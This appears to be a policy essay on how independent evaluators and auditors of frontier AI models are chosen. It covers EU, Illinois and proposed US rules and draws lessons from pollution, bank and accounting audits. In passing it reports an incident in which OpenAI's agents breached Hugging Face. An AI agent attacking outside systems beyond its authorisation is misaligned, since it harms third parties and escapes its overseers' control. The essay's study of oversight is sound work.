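Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. The outsiders must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. To count as adequately qualified, they must meet these tests:

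- They need significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- They need appropriate information security.
- They must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the Code's process. It can also proceed without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

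The second exception gives developers an indirect way to refuse evaluators. The developer judges who is qualified, so it could turn down every strict applicant and report that it had found nobody suitable. But it must justify having no outside evaluators in its report to the European Commission's AI Office. If it appoints someone, it must explain the choice. The Code does not require it to list the people it rejected, although that list would be more useful for detecting whether it had screened out strict applicants.

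### Audit laws and bills in the United States

#### Illinois

Illinois passed the first US state law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the first audit requirements take effect in January 2028. Violations can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

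Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer hires the auditor. The developer can therefore avoid an individual by hiring a different firm, and it also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. A strict auditor could show that a company broke its own promises, but the audit would be a minor risk for a company that promised little.

New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement. It was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's lobbying against the Illinois law.

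#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create two levels of outside review nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the requirements would depend on a developer's size over the previous three years.

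A large developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The audit report would list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had.

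A *very large* developer is one that has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge both whether the developer keeps its promises and whether its safety measures are good enough. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

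The licensing system would exclude organisations that cannot show their independence from the AI industry. An organisation could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, which would give it a reason to be strict. But a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation.

The bill's audit and verification rules give developers no right to object to an individual. A very large developer that tried to exclude one member of a verifier's team might violate its duty to provide access, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access, and the loss of a key expert should count as one. The developer might reply that it was applying a "reasonable" security protocol, which the bill allows. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating whether such protocols can exclude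 named people.

The Commerce Department could also order extra assessments, for example to check an earlier finding. The bill allows it to require a report from "a licensed" verifier, and doesn't require this to be the one the developer hired. If courts read the phrase broadly, the government could send in a second organisation that the developer did not choose.

An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have gone further by putting the Energy Department in charge of testing. The department would test models itself and arrange independent assessments where feasible, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that did not take part could not release their models.

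### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposal

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the White House's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

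In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company chooses its own auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for standards to audit against.

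Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord leaves a critical gap by not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and still say it had met the deadline.

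In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside frontier labs and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

A law that requires embedded evaluators could let the labs choose them, as Illinois does with auditors, or have an agency choose them, as the EU does. Sacks's charge would be harder to sustain against a law that didn't let the labs choose. Anthropic could support such a clause without waiting for Congress by letting an outside body choose some of its current evaluators.

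### Should governments make the choice?

The main advantage of an official appointment is that the developer can't leave strict evaluators off the list. Legal power also helps an agency set the terms of the work. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. An agency with powers like the Commission's could have chosen the investigators and the questions, at least for a model on the market.

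An appointed expert would also depend less on the developer for future work, but might depend on the government instead. An expert who wants another appointment from the Commission has a reason to tell it what it wants to hear. This may be why the Commission must consider experts' earlier appointments when judging their independence, though the regulation does not give the reason.

Governments may also struggle to find enough experts, though they do have some capacity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence.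 So evaluators may not be independent of developers even when governments choose them.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to expect a shortage of verifiers too. Very large developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

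A government might also exclude a researcher who has criticised its policies, or choose a hostile one to punish a company it dislikes. The implementing regulation gives no special appeal to people the Commission never selects, so they would have to rely on general remedies, such as the EU's courts or Ombudsman. In the United States, the Cato Institute (2026) argued that the White House contravenes the rule of law by keeping its framework for voluntary model testing secret. Secret testing rules make it very hard for outsiders to tell whether officials chose the testers fairly.

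The FRONTIER Act guards mainly against industry influence. It would require the audit office to examine whether verifiers are independent of AI companies, but not whether they are independent of the officials who license them. Adding the second question to the yearly report would take little extra work.

Official appointment still seems better than letting the developer choose, provided that the government publishes its criteria and has enough qualified people. Congress could also divide the power to choose evaluators by keeping the FRONTIER Act's licensed pool but assigning verifiers to developers at random. Developers could object for cause to individual staff, and someone outside both the company and the Commerce Department could decide those objections. Random assignment would work badly if only two or three organisations had licences, or if only one understood a particular risk.

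## How much the choice of inspector changes what is found

Refusing a strict inspector does harm only if the remaining inspectors would find or report less. There seems to be no published experiment on this with evaluators of AI models, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits, bank examinations and company accounts. Some inspectors and auditors in these fields are clearly stricter than others. The same person can also report very different results depending on who chooses and pays them, which weakens oversight even when the inspected party refuses nobody.

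### Random assignment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, were audited under new rules, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

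The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper measurements usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
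- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks earned more than auditors whose readings did not.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some factories that were still audited under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke as over the legal limit, but the researchers found that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

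The factories under the new rules then polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so stricter auditors do not explain the improvement. The Gujarat results are better evidence that auditors adjust their reports to please whoever hires them than that factories had filtered out strict auditors.

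The experiment changed auditors' assignment, pay and re-checks together, so it can't show what random assignment would do alone. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still skip them, and an auditor who faces re-checks still gains from a reputation for leniency if factories choose their auditors. An AI company that gave up its veto over evaluators and changed nothing else would adopt only part of what the experiment tested.

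Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far too little to pay for real measurements. AI evaluators probably start from a much higher standard, which leaves less room for improvement.

### Bank examiners who take turns

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow a schedule, so a bank cannot arrange to be examined by the lenient supervisor in a bad year. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

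Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The average gap between federal and state ratings was about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own ratings over time. The gap was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

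Some evidence suggests that the federal examiners' harsher ratings were often correct. States with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later. A weak local economy could explain part of these correlations, because state supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which is also when banks are more likely to fail.

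Before the rotation began, banks had both supervisors in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two took turns. Banks could also tell which supervisor was tougher, since some began adjusting their books as a federal examination approached.

Concern for the local economy, along with shortages of money and staff, explained some of the state examiners' leniency. The study found no support for the idea that they went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, so corruption was apparently not the cause.

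The rotation covers only banks rated 1 or 2. It stops for troubled banks (Columbia SIPA, 2026), so it offers no comparison for the banks where a strict examiner might matter most. It also compares agencies, whereas an objection to a named inspector removes one person.

#### Differences between individual examiners

*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) compared lead bank examiners. Supervisors rotate these examiners among the banks in a state or region, so tough and lenient examiners should see similar banks on average. The researchers predicted each rating from the bank's financial data and attributed the difference between the actual and predicted ratings to the examiner's discretion.

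That difference averaged 0.12 rating points, 20 percent more than the gap between state and federal supervisors. In simulations, a healthy bank that would otherwise get a 2 had a 4.2 percent chance of getting a 3 or worse at each examination because of who the lead examiner was. This effect is large, since only 6.7 percent of banks with a 2 moved to a 3 overall. Another 5 percent of the banks that should have had a 2 got a 1, and so received less supervision than they needed.

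A bank would have good reason to care which examiner it is assigned. Banks whose ratings were one point worse because of a tough examiner raised their capital by 24 percent of the median level within a year and lent much less.

This is the strongest evidence here that individuals differ, but it doesn't show that the tough ones find more real problems. A revised version, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), classes the consistent differences between examiners as noise, because examiners with similar banks should on average reach similar ratings. A consistently tough examiner could still be closer to the truth than a lenient one.

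Overall, examiners' judgement also predicted later trouble better than a simple model that used only financial data. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners gave it an overall rating of 3 because they distrusted its management, although they rated every other component 2.

### Companies that change auditors

Unlike bank examiners, financial auditors can be dismissed by the companies they audit. *Opinion shopping* means choosing an auditor to get a favourable opinion on the accounts. Earlier US studies had concluded that this did not work, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones.

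Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, showed why comparing audit opinions before and after companies switch auditors is misleading. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the finances of 100 companies are getting worse. Last year their auditors criticised the accounts of 30. This year the same auditors would criticise 80, but the companies all switch to new auditors, who criticise 60. The rise from 30 to 60 makes switching seem to have backfired, but 20 more companies would have been criticised if none had switched.

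Lennox used data on UK companies that changed auditors and companies that kept them to predict the opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision. The predicted opinions were unfavourable more often than the actual ones, which suggests that companies were successfully shopping for favourable opinions. He would have reached the wrong conclusion if he had left out the companies that kept their auditors.

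Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to US companies and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Audit committees were less likely to approve these dismissals than other dismissals, but when a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. In either case, the committee can lose the members most willing to stop the company from choosing a lenient auditor.

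These results depend on predicted opinions, since nobody can observe what the dismissed auditor would have written. If the companies that switched differed in some way that Lennox's model did not account for, the estimates could be wrong.

A later study of distressed US companies offers a better check on who was right, because some of the companies went bankrupt. It covered 11,628 company-years and estimated that 57 percent of the companies engaged in opinion shopping, either by switching auditors or by keeping a lenient one. According to the American Accounting Association, which published the study in its journal, 16 percent of the shoppers received a warning that they might not survive, compared with 28 percent of the others. The business magazine CFO reported that among 142 companies that later went bankrupt, 45 percent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19 percent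 of the rest. Auditors cannot foresee every bankruptcy, but a gap that large suggests many shoppers avoided warnings they deserved.

#### Changing the person but not the firm

The closest match to objecting to a named inspector comes from a few studies of companies that keep their audit firm but get a different partner to lead the audit. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used Lennox's method in China, where the partners' names are public, and found that companies got more favourable audit opinions by influencing the firm's decision to change partners.

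*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found no such effect in Spain, although companies there did shop successfully for opinions by changing audit firms. Filtering by individual is possible but not inevitable. Whether it happens may depend on how readily a firm gives in to a client, so an evaluating organisation's willingness to defend its staff could matter as much as the wording of the contract.

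### What refusals can do to a team

An invented example shows how much a few refusals could lower the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose nine people are qualified to look for a particular flaw in an AI model. Three are strict and would each find it with probability 0.6, three are average (0.4) and three are lenient (0.2). The evaluating organisation picks a team of three at random.

If the evaluators work independently, the team misses the flaw only when all three members miss it. For example, a team with one person of each type misses it with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. The average chance of missing the flaw across all 84 possible teams is exactly 0.21, so a random team finds it 79 percent of the time.

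Now suppose the company refuses the three strict evaluators. Only 20 teams are possible:

| Team | Number of teams | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three average | 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |
| Two average, one lenient | 9 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288 |
| One average, two lenient | 9 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 |
| Three lenient | 1 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |

The average chance of a miss is (0.216 + 9 × 0.288 + 9 × 0.384 + 0.512) ÷ 20 = 0.339, so the team finds the flaw 66 percent of the time.

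Assuming that evaluators work independently is likely to overstate how much a team will find, because evaluators who trained together or use the same tools tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, a strict evaluator finds everything that a more lenient one finds, plus some harder flaws, so the team finds no more than its strictest member would find alone.

Of the 84 possible teams, 64 include a strict evaluator, 19 have an average one as their strictest member and one has only lenient members. On average, a team finds the flaw (64 × 0.6 + 19 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 84 = 55 percent of the time. The three refusals leave 20 possible teams, which on average find it (19 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 39 percent of the time.

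| Strict evaluators refused | Found, if evaluators miss flaws independently | Found, if they miss the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 55% |
| One | 76% | 53% |
| Two | 72% | 48% |
| Three | 66% | 39% |

Refusals do more damage when evaluators miss the same things. The team then loses almost a third of its chance of finding the flaw, compared with about a sixth when evaluators are independent. Real teams probably fall somewhere in between.

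Each refusal also does more damage than the one before. The first lowers the chance of finding a flaw by only about three percentage points, because two other strict evaluators can still join the team, while the third lowers it by at least six. A cap of one refusal would therefore prevent most of the harm in this example. The calculation assumes that no flaw takes a rare skill to recognise. If only one person could recognise a flaw, refusing that person would reduce the chance of finding it to zero, which is why Iran's removal of enrichment experts worried the IAEA more than the removal of the same number of other inspectors would have.

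Refusing three people at random would leave the average at 79 percent. The number of refusals is therefore of little use without some idea of who was refused, and any test for biased refusals has to compare the people the company refused with those it accepted.

A company that chooses the whole team can reduce the chance of finding the flaw much more than one with a veto. If it knew which three evaluators were lenient and picked them, they would find the flaw 49 percent of the time when working independently and only 20 percent of the time with complete overlap.

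### Softer findings without any refusal

An overseer who hopes to be invited back might describe a serious flaw as moderate, or mention it only in an appendix. Softening a finding pays when:

added chance of exclusion × value of future access > value of reporting the finding plainly

Suppose future access to a developer is worth $2 million to an evaluating organisation, and reporting one serious flaw plainly is worth $150,000 in reputation and donor support. If plain reporting raises the chance of exclusion by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is $100,000, and the organisation still gains by reporting plainly. At 10 points, the expected loss is $200,000, and it would do better to soften the report. The break-even point is 150,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 7.5 percentage points.

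An evaluator with no interest in money can face the same choice. Suppose it cares only about getting flaws fixed, and expects another year of access to reveal ten flaws as serious as the one it has just found. It would then soften the finding if reporting it plainly would raise the chance of exclusion by more than 10 percentage points. It might sincerely believe it was acting in the public interest.

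Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. An evaluator who doesn't fear exclusion might therefore still soften a finding to avoid a narrower assignment next time.

Small changes in evaluators' behaviour would add up. In the example of nine evaluators, suppose the company refuses nobody, but each evaluator independently describes one in four of the flaws they find so mildly that readers miss them. The evaluators' individual chances of usefully reporting a flaw fall from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. A random team then reports the flaw 66 percent of the time, the same as when the company refuses all three strict evaluators. If each evaluator softened their descriptions of half the flaws in this way, the figure would be 49 percent.

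Re-checks can make softening less worthwhile for the evaluator. If an outsider repeats 20 percent of the work, as in Gujarat, and exposure would cost the evaluator $500,000, softening has an extra expected cost of $100,000, which raises the break-even point from 7.5 to 12.5 percentage points. But a re-check also requires access, so it would not help much if the company could refuse the person doing it.

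#### Do overseers really behave this way?

The Gujarat results suggest that the choice of inspector changes what is found, at least when scrutiny is weak. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

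In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) measured how important each client of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms, was to the local office that audited it. They found that offices were no softer on the clients they depended on most, and were more likely to warn that such a client might not survive. One plausible reason is that if a large client collapsed after a clean opinion, the office could face lawsuits and a ruined reputation.

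AI evaluators are in a weaker position than the offices of the Big Five accounting firms were. An office that lost its largest client usually had many others, while there are only a few frontier AI developers. Investors can also sue an accounting firm over a bad audit, but an evaluator that understates a flaw in an AI model may face no comparable penalty. Reputation still gives evaluators some reason to report accurately, particularly if others examine the same model and publish what they find.

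### When the strict inspector is wrong

Sometimes the strict auditor a company avoids is also a poor one. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) studied US companies that moved from one office of their audit firm to another between 2000 and 2017. The moves helped companies avoid warnings that they might not survive, and this happened more often when their risk of bankruptcy was low. Companies that succeeded tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings. They also later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that tried and failed, so many of them had probably avoided a mistaken warning.

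In the example of nine evaluators, suppose the three strict ones also raise false alarms on 30 percent of sound models, while the other six do so on 5 percent. A random team then raises at least one false alarm on 35 percent of sound models, compared with 14 percent if the strict evaluators are excluded.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on how common the flaw is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 models in 100 have the flaw, refusing the strict evaluators means missing about 2.6 more flawed models and avoiding about 17 false alarms. The refusals would do more good than harm only if missing a flawed model were less than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

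For a dangerous flaw, that seems unlikely. A developer can also answer a false alarm with evidence, but nobody can correct a miss they don't know about. Independently retesting disputed findings would remove many false alarms without excluding the inspectors who raised them.

An evaluator who seems strict might also be no better than the others at finding flaws. If all nine found the flaw 40 percent of the time and some just wrote harsher reports, a team of three would find it 78 percent of the time before and after the refusals. The company would have avoided bad publicity without making the evaluation less accurate. The bank studies do not rule this out, because they measure individual examiners mainly by how harsh their ratings are.

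An evaluator who searches harder for flaws at one company than at its rivals may make that company look worse even if every reported problem is real. Refusing this evaluator would make the comparison between companies fairer, but more of the company's flaws would go undiscovered. Sending the same evaluator to all the companies would avoid that loss, if the companies would accept the risk to their trade secrets.

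Finally, the replacements may be as good as the evaluators who were refused. If all three are equally strict, the team's success rate returns to 79 percent and the main harm is delay. If one is strict, one average and one lenient, it recovers only to 71 percent. Even good replacements may do worse at first. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, argues that new auditors are less well informed and that forcing companies to change auditors regularly could make audit reports less accurate. If three strict replacements initially find the flaw with probability 0.5 because they don't yet know the company's systems, the team finds it 75 percent of the time, though the remaining gap should close as they learn.

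## Which reasons for refusing a person hold up

A state or company can be right to refuse an inspector or auditor even if the inspection gets weaker, because that person's presence might have done more harm than a weaker inspection would. But a company with a real fear and a company that wants someone more lenient will give much the same reasons.

### The case for the overseen party

A company that admits the wrong person may never repair the damage, because it can't undo what a rival learns about how it trains its models. By contrast, if an evaluator misses a flaw in a model, the next one may still find it. The company also usually has to act on suspicion, because spies and leakers hide what they do and the company tends to get proof only after the leak.

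The refused evaluator loses fairly little. Nobody has a right to inspect a particular company, and the evaluating organisation can often send someone else. The company may also have a reasonable basis for not disclosing its grounds. Its warning about the evaluator might have come from an intelligence agency, or from a former colleague who asked for confidentiality. A false public accusation could also end an innocent person's career.

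Developers can also argue that distrust makes them share less with everyone. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat some of a developer's tests, because doing so would reveal trade secrets or require infrastructure the developer cannot safely share.

This is a good case for allowing some refusals. It is a weaker case for letting the overseen party judge its own reasons, especially where only a few people have the necessary skills. Three questions help to test a proposed ground:

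1. What harm could this person do that another evaluator could not?
2. Would a lighter measure prevent it?
3. Would the same rule exclude a lenient overseer? A ban on owning shares in a rival would. A ban on people who have "shown hostility to the company" would exclude almost nobody but critics.

### Spying for a government

Iraq's objections to UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997 and 1998 show that a state can be right to suspect inspectors of spying. Iraq accused one of them, Scott Ritter, of spying for the US, according to the Acronym Institute.

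In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself. The story came out in two stages:

- **January 1999.** *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for airstrikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept those services' coded radio messages, at UNSCOM's request. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. As Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported, officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow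 Hussein.
- **March 1999.** *The Washington Post* reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not authorised. US technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi commanders' communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that this had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. The technicians were intelligence operatives, according to the newspaper's report as summarised in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

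The administration admitted the first operation. The evidence for the second came partly from unnamed officials, and the White House declined to comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, had flatly denied in January that his staff were spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). If the later report was correct, he may have believed this but been wrong about some of them.

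The harm was serious, since intelligence from an inspection may have helped to direct bombs. But refusing Ritter would not have removed the antennas from the camera equipment. Refusing every American would have kept out the technicians, but also every honest American inspector, and it would not have kept out other countries' intelligence agencies. Ritter said in a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum that British and Israeli intelligence had supported UNSCOM's own eavesdropping until the United States took it over in March 1998.

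The United Nations later tried the lighter measure of changing who employed the inspectors. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. The United Nations (2000) planned for most staff of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, to be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. According to the Arms Control Association, this was partly an attempt to stop intelligence agencies from planting agents in the teams. The change could not remove that risk entirely, because a UN employee could still be a spy. Checking equipment would have dealt with the antennas more directly, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state examine inspectors' equipment when it enters the country.

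A ban on people who work for an intelligence service would exclude lenient inspectors as well as strict ones. A spy may even have more reason to be lenient, because an inspector who causes trouble might not be let back in. Iraq, however, singled out Ritter. According to a PBS chronology, he was a former US Marine intelligence officer whom UNSCOM hired when it decided to be more aggressive. Iraq could plausibly suspect him because of his background, but it also had reason to want him gone because of the job he was hired to do.

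An AI company could face a similar problem if a government lent staff to an evaluating organisation. The company could reasonably require the organisation to employ and pay everyone on the team, and to disclose members' current government work or past intelligence work.

#### Nationality

Nationality alone is a poor reason to refuse an inspector or auditor, because it is not evidence that the person has done or will do anything wrong. Iran's removal of French and German inspectors in 2023 had this defect. The main exception is when a law on export controls or classified information restricts what foreign nationals may see. The inspected state or company then has no choice, but it should have to name the law.

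### Leaks to a competitor

An evaluator's current work for a competitor is one of the strongest grounds for refusal, because evaluators can leak secrets by accident. The same risk was a weakness in Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), some people considered such reviews unlikely because the labs compete so fiercely.

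An unproven accusation of leaking is a much weaker reason to refuse someone. In January 2026, sources close to the AI company Thinking Machines alleged that a co-founder had shared confidential information with rivals. OpenAI hired him anyway and told its staff that it did not share Thinking Machines' concerns, as Gizmodo reported. The allegation has not been publicly proved or disproved. Because companies can disagree this much about the same person, one company's allegation should not be enough to keep an evaluator out of another.

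A rule against working for rivals would exclude lenient evaluators as well as strict ones, but only if it applied automatically. OpenAI accepted Goodfire despite Anthropic's investment in it. That may have been sensible, but a company that can waive conflicts at will can accept the conflicted evaluators it expects to be lenient and refuse the others.

### Money and jobs

Financial ties are the most familiar ground for refusing an auditor. They can bias a person in either direction, and the overseen party has a reason to complain about only one of them:

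| Tie | Likely bias | Would the overseen party object? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the overseen company | Too lenient | Probably not |
| Shares in a competitor | Too harsh | Yes |
| Job offer from the overseen company | Too lenient | Probably not |
| Job offer from a competitor | Too harsh | Yes |
| Left the overseen company on good terms | Too lenient | Probably not |
| Left the overseen company after a dispute | Too harsh | Yes |

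The evaluating organisation or a neutral outsider therefore has to apply the same rules to everybody.

The rules also have to cover families. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, who still works there, while their father is an investor. None of the specific questions in the AEF-1 checklist would catch this.

#### Former employees

Former employees know the most about a developer and also have the most obvious conflicts of interest. They may still have friends or shares there, or they may have left in anger. But they know which internal tests nobody trusts and which teams were short of staff, and an outsider could take weeks to find that out.

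A valid rule on past employment can therefore still act as a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people are qualified to look for a flaw in a developer's model, and ten of them used to work there:

- Five left as critics. Each would find and report the flaw 60 percent of the time, because they know where to look.
- Five left on good terms. They also know where to look but tend to believe their friends' explanations, so each would report it 20 percent of the time.
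- The 20 people who never worked there would each report it 30 percent of the time.

| Rule | People left | Average chance of reporting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees may take part | 30 | 33% |
| No former employees | 20 | 30% |
| No former employees, but the developer waives the rule for the friendly five | 25 | 28% |

The strict ban loses some useful knowledge but at least treats critics and friends the same. The waiver makes things worse, because the developer keeps the people most inclined to believe it. A rule that excluded only the five friendly people would raise the average to 36 percent, but it would be very hard to write, because all five would sincerely call themselves impartial.

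The length of the ban also matters. AI systems change quickly, so a four-year ban would exclude people until most of what they knew was out of date. A ban of six months or a year would keep out people who had just left but let them return while their knowledge was still useful. People who still own shares need a separate rule, because waiting does not remove that conflict.

### Past breaches of confidentiality

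Someone who has leaked secrets before is an obvious risk, so this reason for refusal easily passes the first test. It is harder to decide what counts as a breach. Accounts can differ widely, as they did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The three were employees rather than outside evaluators, but the dispute was partly about what they had told an outside evaluator.

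*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

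OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the firings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job", said OpenAI told him in person that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR.

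The researchers answered in a four-page letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can now take disputes about its own access. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate reply for each person:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation without precedent, while the company was still developing those policies.
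- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, which IT failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model. No neutral body has publicly judged either side's account. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess".
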